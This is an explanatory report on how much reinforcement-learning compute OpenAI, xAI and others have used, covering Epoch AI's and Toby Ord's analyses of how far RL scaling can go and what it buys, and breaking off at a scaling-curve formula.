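# Reinforcement learning compute at OpenAI and xAI, and Epoch AI's analyses of how far it can scale

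## What have OpenAI and xAI disclosed about their RL compute?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since 2024, developers of large language models have used it to build "reasoning models", which write out long chains of working before they answer. RL compute is the computation used in this stage of training, including generating the attempts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the Grok models, each reported in 2025 that they had raised their RL compute about tenfold from one model to the next, but neither published how much the earlier model had used. That same year, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used OpenAI's report to forecast how long such growth could last.

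### How RL uses compute

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Pretraining has traditionally used most of the compute. RL comes later and trains the model on tasks.

In one common version of RL, the model makes several separate attempts at the same problem, such as finding the remainder when 7 to the power 100 is divided by 5. Each complete attempt, from the prompt to the score, is called an episode (or rollout), and the number of attempts is the group size, here eight. A grader, in this case a few lines of code, gives one point to each attempt that ends in the right answer, 1, and zero to the others. If three attempts succeed, the average score is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it. The algorithm uses these differences to change the model's weights, the billions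 of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens in the three successful attempts become a little more likely and the tokens in the five failed ones a little less. It then moves on to new problems. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing and the compute used on that problem is wasted.

Training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning requires a reliable way to check its answers, but not written model solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* explains that the method took hold first in mathematics and programming because of this need for reliable checks.

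Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 1e26 FLOP means 10^26 operations. There are two usual ways to calculate a total, and the difference between them matters for Grok 4.

One way to estimate RL compute is to count tokens. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, a small model with 14 billion weights, for 90 RL steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem, for a total of 46,080 attempts. Epoch AI assumed an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt, or about 460 million tokens in all, and applied a rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight per token. This gives about 4e19 FLOP, which is tiny by the field's standards.

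The other way to estimate RL compute is to count chips and hours. Nvidia reported that the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model took 140,000 H100-hours. An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, but no training run keeps a chip fully busy, so Epoch assumed 30% of that speed, which gives 1.5e23 FLOP. The 30% is a guess based on ordinary large-scale training, where 30 to 40% is typical, and Epoch noted that the figure for RL could be different.

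When companies disclose RL compute at all, they usually show it on the horizontal axis of a chart. The axis is usually logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that such charts make progress look better than it is. If accuracy rises ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, the chart shows a straight line, even though the third gain takes a hundred times as much compute as the first. If the company also leaves the numbers off the axis, readers can at best work out the ratio of compute between two dots, but not how much compute either one used.

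### OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3

OpenAI published the first well-known chart of this kind on 12 September 2024, with o1, its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) has two scatter plots of accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, counting one attempt per problem. One plots accuracy against "train-time compute" and the other against "test-time compute", which is the computation a finished model uses while it answers. Accuracy rises with both. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI removed the numbers from them.

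OpenAI's AIME results help distinguish the two kinds of compute, which are easy to confuse. o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when it used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts. The weights were the same throughout, so all of the improvement came from inference scaling, which means using more compute on each question after training has finished. The left-hand plot instead shows the effect of training, which changes the weights. OpenAI described what the plot measures in passing, in a sentence saying that o1 improves "with more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)".

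OpenAI previewed o1's successor, o3, that December. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed its lead over o1 to larger-scale RL, according to The Decoder, but did not say how much larger. When it released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported a tenfold increase for o3, "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". In the launch livestream, OpenAI also showed a chart of AIME accuracy that places the final version of o3 a factor of ten to the right of the final o1, but the presenters did not explain the horizontal axis.

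Epoch AI thinks the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 is most likely in RL compute alone, not total training compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25% on the AIME. If o3 took 1e26 FLOP in total, to pick a figure for illustration, that early version would have taken 1e22, about a three-hundredth of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to pretrain its V3 model. A model trained with so little compute should do very badly on the AIME, since even GPT-4o, which was fully pretrained, averaged only 12%. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have to have trained a whole series of o1 versions on mostly unfinished pretraining, which would be strange. If it shows RL compute, every dot is a fully pretrained model, and the dots on the left have had very little RL.

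OpenAI's wording also strongly suggests that the tenfold increase was in RL compute. The April statement appears under the heading "Continuing to scale reinforcement learning" and says the company is retracing the scaling path of its earlier GPT models, "this time in RL".

It is less clear what OpenAI counts as RL compute, and Epoch said it did not know how the company measures it. The two halves of the April sentence may also overlap. RL compute grows with the number and length of episodes, so if o3 wrote much longer chains of reasoning during training, part of the tenfold increase in training compute may have gone to longer episodes rather than more of them. OpenAI gave no breakdown. Comparing o1 with o3 does not isolate the effect of compute either, because OpenAI also used RL to teach o3 to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter.

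### xAI's statement about Grok 4

xAI went further three months later. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), published on 9 July, the company wrote that it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale". It credited new infrastructure and algorithms with a sixfold gain in the compute efficiency of its training, and a large data-collection effort with extending its checkable tasks from mainly mathematics and code to many more fields. The run, it said, had used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously".

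That last phrase is ambiguous in the same way as OpenAI's, and journalists interpreted it differently. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information took it to mean ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* applied it to the training of the model as a whole. A slide from the launch livestream supports Palazzolo's reading. It showed Grok 4 using as much pretraining compute as Grok 3, and as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If each model's pretraining took 1 unit of compute, Grok 4 used 2 units in total. If its RL compute was ten times Grok 3's, Grok 3 used 0.1 units for RL and 1.1 in total, so total compute rose by a factor of about 1.8. The slide's proportions fit a tenfold rise in RL compute well, but they rule out a tenfold rise in total compute because Grok 3's pretraining alone used half as much compute as all of Grok 4's training.

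The sixfold efficiency gain could mean that xAI's software got more operations per second out of each chip, or that the model learned more from each operation. xAI did not specify which, or whether the order-of-magnitude increase in compute already includes the gain. "More compute" most plainly means more raw computation, with the efficiency gain on top. In that case, the effective increase was more than tenfold, perhaps much more. If xAI instead included the gain in its multiple, a tenfold increase would have required less than twice the raw compute. The plain meaning seems more likely, but this is uncertain.

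The slide set off a dispute over how much RL compute Grok 4 had received. Outside observers guessed that pretraining took about 3e26 FLOP. If RL matched that, as the slide suggested, Grok 4 had received another 3e26 FLOP of RL, an amount no developer had claimed before. Another outside estimate put its RL at about 6e25 FLOP, a fifth of pretraining. The reply was that the slide and the lower estimate could both be right, because the slide might compare GPU-time while the estimate compares FLOP.

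The two differ because a chip does less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once and keep its arithmetic units busy. In RL the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory again, and much of their arithmetic capacity sits idle while they wait. Attempts in 2025 ran to tens of thousands of tokens.

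Running 100,000 H100s for 90 days would provide about 7.8e11 chip-seconds, or 7.8e26 FLOP if every chip ran at full speed throughout.

| Use of the same 90 days | Share of full speed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 40% | 3.1e26 |
| RL, nearly all of it spent writing attempts | 8% | 6.2e25 |
| RL, half the time writing attempts, half updating weights | 24% on average | 1.9e26 |

The chips, days and electricity bill are the same in all three rows. The fivefold gap between the first two comes from xAI's prices for Grok 4, which were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Processing input is computationally close to pretraining, while generating output is close to RL. The price ratio is a crude measure of chip efficiency because prices also reflect margins and commercial strategy. The third row reflects the fact that RL also includes weight updates, which run about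 as efficiently as pretraining. On these assumptions, a sensible range for Grok 4's RL compute is therefore from a fifth of its pretraining compute to roughly the same amount.

GPU-time is the right unit for questions about a company's budget. By that measure, xAI would have needed a far larger cluster or a far longer run to increase its RL tenfold again. Epoch uses FLOP to compare RL with the largest training runs. If the low estimate for Grok 4 is right, its RL compute in FLOP could grow another fivefold before it matched pretraining.

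### Statements since Grok 4

OpenAI's tenfold figure covers only the increase in RL compute from o1 to o3. The same multiple may not apply to GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than four months after the o3 post, or to later models.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 (Singh, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*), and the business is now called SpaceXAI. In June it bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

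By then Cursor, a smaller company, had made a more striking statement about RL than either OpenAI or xAI. Cursor trains its own coding models, called Composer, and released Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026 (TestingCatalog, *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks*, 2026). According to the summary in Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor said it had scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, adds on its blog that post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, used more compute than pretraining the base model.

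This is a cleaner comparison than o1 with o3 or Grok 3 with Grok 4 because the base model stayed the same. If nearly all the post-training was RL, and the factor of 20 refers to compute, then Composer 1 had already received RL compute equal to at least roughly 5% of its pretraining compute. But the amount of RL compute needed to exceed pretraining depends on the size of the base model's training run. A developer starting from a base model trained with 1e24 FLOP needs a hundredth as much as one starting from a 1e26 FLOP model. Cursor doesn't give this figure for its base model, so the absolute amount of RL compute can't be calculated from its multiple.

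Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names the later model's base as Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a Cursor chart that attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to Cursor's additional training and RL, and 15% to Moonshot's work. The RL share is unknown because Cursor also continued pretraining the model. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. Because that figure refers to total compute, it can't be used as a measure of RL compute.

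The Grok releases of 2026 came with more description of RL but fewer measurements. SpaceXAI wrote in *Introducing Grok 4.5* (8 July 2026) that it had "scaled reinforcement learning" over hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly multi-step software engineering and other technical work. Single episodes could run for many hours while learning continued across tens of thousands of GPUs. Cursor, its partner on the model, described in its own *Introducing Grok 4.5* how groups of AI agents built the RL environments (the simulated settings and graders in which the model practised). Engineers had to make many of the problems too hard for even frontier models, since a model learns nothing from a problem it always solves. Neither company disclosed the amount of RL compute in FLOP, as a share of total compute or as a multiple of an earlier Grok's.

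In August, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) described a longer "supplemental training run" than its predecessor's, but this run came before RL. The company listed kinds of task used in the RL stage, including knowledge work, web development and computer-aided design, but again did not disclose how much compute it used.

xAI has disclosed Grok 4.8's parameter count but not its RL compute. Musk announced on 14 September that the model had 2.5 trillion parameters (weights) and would finish training that week and start RL, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). On 10 November, he said that it had entered RL and that new C and C++ software for RL and inference was one reason for the delay, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). The parameter count determines the compute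 per token, but calculating the total also requires the number of tokens.

### The missing numbers

Neither OpenAI nor xAI said in these statements how many FLOP its RL used, which is the omission that matters most for any forecast. OpenAI's statement about an additional order of magnitude is consistent with very different starting points. If o1 used 1e23 FLOP of RL, then o3 used 1e24, and RL could grow another hundredfold before reaching 1e26, roughly the scale of the largest training runs when o3 came out. If o1 used 1e25, o3 had already reached that scale.

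OpenAI's charts for o1 and a chart in xAI's Grok 4 post don't show how much RL compute the companies used, because their compute axes have no numbers. The xAI chart plots Grok 4's progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert-level questions, against an axis labeled only "Compute".

Before a final run, a developer has to find out which problems, graders and training settings work, and it may train many models in parallel to do so. Epoch AI said these experiments might cost far more than the final run, but it found no information about them from any developer, including the relatively open ones.

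## How far did Epoch AI expect RL to scale, and was it right?

Because OpenAI published no FLOP figures, outsiders had to estimate how much room RL had left to grow. In May 2025, Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, concluded that RL compute could keep rising tenfold every few months for perhaps another year. By then the RL stage would be as large as the biggest complete training runs, and after that it could grow only as fast as they did, about fourfold a year. He wrote this in Epoch's newsletter, which gives its authors' views, not the institute's.

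### Estimating o1 and o3 from other models

The most useful comparison was DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with benchmark scores close to o1's. In an earlier issue of the newsletter, Ege Erdil estimated that R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and took about 6e23 FLOP. He put the cost at roughly $1 million, about 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model, V3. But similar scores don't imply similar compute. o1 cost much more to run than R1, so it was probably a larger model, and larger models need more FLOP per token. Differences in efficiency could push the estimate either way, since DeepSeek had fewer chips and more reason to economise, while OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

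Two other models used far less RL. Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 1.5e23 FLOP, under 1% of the compute Meta had used to pretrain the original base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Phi-4-reasoning used 4e19 FLOP, under 0.01% of its pretraining compute. Both score well, and Llama-Nemotron roughly matches R1 and o1. But before RL, Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron to imitate reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Other companies had therefore already done part of the RL behind the two models' abilities. A model that advances the frontier, as o1 did, can't be trained this way because there is no stronger reasoning model to imitate.

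Josh You's last clue came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, and that "$1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He added that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. V3's pretraining used 3e24 FLOP and cost about $6 million. At that rate, $1 million buys roughly 5e23 FLOP, close to Erdil's figure for R1, and $200 million buys roughly 1e26. But Amodei may not have had a particular model in mind, and he could only guess what his competitors had spent.

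The largest training runs of the time used more than 1e26 FLOP in total. Josh You inferred that o1, and most likely o3, used less RL compute than that, though probably not by many orders of magnitude. The evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

### The convergence argument

The forecast compares two growth rates. o3 had ten times o1's RL compute and came out four months later. At that pace, RL compute would grow 1,000-fold (10 × 10 × 10) in a year. The total training compute of the largest runs, called the compute frontier, was growing about fourfold a year. At these rates, the gap between the two would shrink by a factor of about 250 (1,000/4) each year.

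If the most advanced models had received as much RL as R1, 6e23 FLOP, the gap to 1e26 FLOP was a factor of 167. If that gap shrank 250-fold a year, it would close in about 11 months, by which time both figures would have grown to roughly 3.6e26 FLOP. If o3 had already used ten times as much RL compute as R1, the gap would close in about six months.

The table shows how many months RL compute takes to catch up with a frontier that starts at 1e26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year.

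| RL compute at the start | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 (near Llama-Nemotron Ultra) | 11 | 15 | 20 | 32 |
| 6e23 (R1) | 8 | 11 | 15 | 24 |
| 6e24 (ten times R1) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 13 |

Epoch AI's own range was three to five months. The seven-month column counts from o1's preview in September 2024, while the four-month interval counts from its full release that December. Counting from the preview roughly doubles the time to convergence. Josh You extrapolated from only one interval, which is a bigger weakness than his uncertainty about the starting point. At his central rate, a tenfold error in the starting point moves the convergence date by only five months.

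Growth in RL compute has to slow once it catches up with pretraining compute, because RL is then a large share of the total. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. Once RL also takes 100 units, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, which is five and a half times as much.

This argument implies a limit on how fast RL compute can grow, but not that each tenfold increase will improve a model less than the last. Josh You still thought progress might slow, because charts from OpenAI and DeepSeek showed accuracy rising roughly with the logarithm of RL compute. On that trend, a year's progress depends on how many orders of magnitude of compute the developer adds. Thousandfold annual growth adds three orders of magnitude and fourfold growth adds 0.6, so the gains from extra RL compute would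 come at a fifth of the earlier pace.

He said this could be wrong in either direction. Developers might run out of suitable hard problems before they ran out of chips, or RL might work poorly outside mathematics and coding. But if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains so far, progress could continue after compute growth slowed.

### GPT-5 and the forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) extended the argument that September. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each new GPT generation. But GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year, and still outperformed it on tasks such as coding and search.

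The newsletter illustrated this with hypothetical budgets. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training, such as $200 million and $2 million for GPT-4.5. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance with $20 million of pretraining, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark. Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 had actually cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million.

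OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thought OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, which need more compute on larger models. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

On the same budgets, the shift to post-training could give only a temporary saving. A $2 million post-training budget that grows tenfold every four months would match the $20 million pretraining budget after four months and reach $2 billion after a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire R&D compute budget for 2025, including experiments, was about $9 billion. The newsletter therefore predicted that post-training could not keep growing at this rate for "much more than a year", that OpenAI would go back to making the whole training run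 larger, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Shortages of pretraining data or RL environments could make this forecast wrong, and the return to the old trend might not last long.

### The cost of experiments

These forecasts concern the final training run, which takes only a small part of a developer's research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. They estimated 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it falls to about 12% without that model family.

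A company that spends a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs could make those runs ten times larger by putting all of that compute into them. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, this would postpone the limit by only four months. Experiments probably have to grow along with RL, though, which would bring the limit sooner. In the illustration above, post-training would reach a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 R&D compute budget, or $900 million, in under 11 months.

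RL also costs more per FLOP than pretraining because it uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in RL, and they used an even lower range for RL in their appendix. On these assumptions, a FLOP of RL typically costs at least twice as much as one of pretraining.

### What happened to the forecasts

xAI claimed parity between RL and pretraining two months after Josh You's analysis, at the launch of Grok 4. If the claim holds in FLOP, convergence came much sooner than a year. On the lower outside estimate, Grok 4's RL was still only a fifth of its pretraining. Working back from a tenfold increase, Grok 3 would have had between 6e24 and 3e25 FLOP of RL, which is 10 to 50 times Erdil's estimate for R1. R1 was therefore probably a poor guide to RL at the frontier even when Josh You used it, and the bottom row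 of the table was closer to the truth.

The GPT-6 forecast has probably come true. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to the Chinese gaming site 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). Each GPU can perform about 2.5e15 16-bit operations a second. Running 100,000 of them for 90 days at 30% of full speed would give about 6e26 FLOP, and even 30 days would give about 2e26. But the length of the run and the chips' real speed are assumptions, and the chip count is not enough to determine how OpenAI divided the work between pretraining and RL.

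Chip supply has grown about as fast as Josh You assumed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* had attributed the pause in ever-larger training runs partly to a shortage of GPUs. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), You estimated that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled over the course of a year, from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. He had little data on how much of that computing power went into individual closed models after early 2025.

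He also expected a second slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will use about 80% of the world's total within five years. After that, their compute, including what they use for RL, can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 fit Epoch's picture less well. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. That total includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more,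 since McCandlish said only "most".

For most of Anthropic's 2026 models, then, RL took less than 1e26 FLOP, however the company divided the total. If RL had grown tenfold every four months from R1's level in January 2025, it would have passed 1e28 FLOP by the middle of 2026. Josh You had said that pace couldn't last, and at Anthropic it clearly didn't. But he expected the compute frontier to limit RL. At fourfold growth, that frontier would have been near 9e26 FLOP by December 2026, and most Claude models stayed well below it. McCandlish credited better algorithms with a large part of recent gains, though he still called compute an important foundation for AI research. Epoch AI had similarly noticed in 2025 that the models with the most training compute were often not the best.

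### Evidence from pretraining loss

Anthropic's total doesn't separate RL from pretraining. Pretraining loss does, although it measures results and not compute. It measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining alone, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan pointed out that RL can't affect this number because it comes after pretraining. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come from something after pretraining.

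oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these examples from Anthropic's post, with scores on a general index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to RL. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but still scores below both reasoning models. The 22-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because it also includes the effects of all other post-training and of the far greater number of tokens reasoning models use to answer each question.

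OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). This supports Epoch's account of GPT-5, in which OpenAI put its effort into post-training. Loss on OpenAI's own code then began to fall about seven times faster, going from about 0.022 a year until February 2026 to 0.156 a year afterwards, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

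The timing fits Epoch's prediction that OpenAI would return to scaling the whole training run, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI did so because RL was reaching a limit. A lower loss can come from more compute, better algorithms or better data. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a different explanation, that OpenAI fixed problems that had held up its pretraining for two years, then used the compute it had accumulated in the meantime. This seems at least as plausible. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

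The slowdown in progress that Josh You thought possible had not clearly appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its capability index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's models have kept roughly that pace since, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because large-scale RL reached Anthropic later.

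According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers noted on 5 December that capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. They suggested that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Another possibility is that RL was adding less each year, but pretraining began to add more at the same time and hid the slowdown. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing the RL compute of successive models, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic included with its loss figures.

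## How much capability does more RL compute buy?

OpenAI's charts suggest that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds roughly the same number of points to a model's score. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that this made further scaling poor value, because RL already used so much compute that another tenfold increase would multiply the cost of the whole training run. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data were too limited to support such a strong conclusion. Experiments on smaller models, for which researchers know how much compute was used, support the general shape of Ord's curve but don't give a reliable estimate for frontier models.

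### Comparing RL with inference

Ord started from the two AIME plots that OpenAI published with o1. The compute axes have no numbers, but he judged that each covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. More RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

He treated the RL slope as half the inference slope. At 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, a 60-point rise takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more compute, while the same rise takes only 100 times more inference compute. By the same rule, ten times more RL compute is worth about three times more inference compute. The rounding matters a little, since at 16.5 points per tenfold increase, the 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times more RL compute.

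Ord checked the slope against the chart from the o3 launch, where accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to his rule. But three of those four orders of magnitude come from o1's training, so only the last one is new evidence.

Ord also compared models at equal numbers of output tokens. o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute, so o1 should need about three times as many tokens to match it, and on OpenAI's graph it does. This is a fair test, although OpenAI also taught o3 to use tools. o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ord noted that this would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute. OpenAI has not published that multiple, so this comparison can't confirm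 the rule.

### The cost of each tenfold increase

The table extends the earlier example of a model whose pretraining takes 100 units of compute.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 101 to 110 | 1.09x |
| 10 to 100 | 110 to 200 | 1.8x |
| 100 to 1,000 | 200 to 1,100 | 5.5x |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,100 to 10,100 | 9.2x |

By Ord's rule, every row gives the same improvement as letting the model write three times as many tokens. In the first row, the developer pays 9% more for training once instead of tripling the cost of every answer. In the third row, it pays 5.5 times as much for training. Ord used xAI's slide to place Grok 4 at the start of the third row, and thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from it. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended.

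More RL can still be worth buying once RL costs as much as pretraining. Suppose a company spends T on training a model, split equally between pretraining and RL, and D on running it. Ten times as much RL would cost an extra 4.5T, while three times as many tokens per answer would cost an extra 2D, so RL is the better purchase if D is more than 2.25 times T. Ord says that frontier developers already spend more on running their models than they spent on training them, so the third row could still make sense for a popular model.

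### Converting RL into pretraining

Ord estimated that matching one GPT-sized jump, a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. He treated 100 times more training compute as worth about 1,000 times more inference compute, citing a 2021 paper by Jones and an estimate by Epoch AI. He then applied his rule that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so three orders of magnitude became six.

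For Grok 4, a millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's cluster with five new data centres, each the size of the whole cluster. Training would then use five years of the world's electricity production. Ord concluded that more RL compute could not feasibly deliver even one more GPT-sized jump.

Ord acknowledges that his estimate of 1,000,000 is an educated guess. His comparison between RL and inference comes from the o1 and o3 charts, but his conversion from pretraining to inference comes from other systems and tasks. Errors grow quickly because the conversions multiply exponents. If 100 times more pretraining were worth 300 times more inference, the estimate would fall to 90,000. If instead RL were as efficient as inference, it would fall to 1,000. But even a thousandfold increase in RL compute, starting from Grok 4's claimed parity between RL and pretraining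 compute, would make the whole training run 500 times larger. Ord's conclusion about a full GPT-sized jump therefore holds even if his estimate is far off, as long as only compute changes.

In 2025, Epoch AI had estimated more directly how much pretraining would match the gains from reasoning training. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times the pretraining compute it had received. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Epoch thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

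That tenfold gain includes the benefit of longer answers. Epoch AI separated this benefit from that of reasoning training by using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and found a roughly even split. If the total gain is tenfold, training and longer thinking each contribute a factor of about three. This split depends on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

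Epoch estimates the gain from introducing reasoning training, starting from almost none, while Ord estimates the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL compute. Both estimates can be right, because the first RL a model receives may improve it far more than later RL does.

### Epoch's objections

Epoch AI agreed with Ord that RL improves models largely by letting them make productive use of longer outputs, and that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, using more inference often seems more efficient than doing more RL. But RL also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference. Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference doesn't apply to those tasks.

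Epoch AI objected that Ord had based the 10,000x figure on slopes read off a few points on charts without numbers, and that better algorithms can change the slope. It cited an experiment in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), where the paper's training method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Epoch thought OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient for o1 and o3, when RL was still a small part of the training cost, and had probably made it more efficient since.

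This objection matters because doubling the slope would make RL as productive as inference on Ord's charts. But the example is weaker than it looks, because Khatri and colleagues found that their GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which explains some of the gap. Algorithmic progress may also have led Ord to overestimate how much extra compute contributed to o3's gains. If OpenAI improved its methods between o1 and o3, some of the measured gain came from those methods.

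### Ceilings and efficiency

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing how different RL methods scale. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured how often the model solved 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

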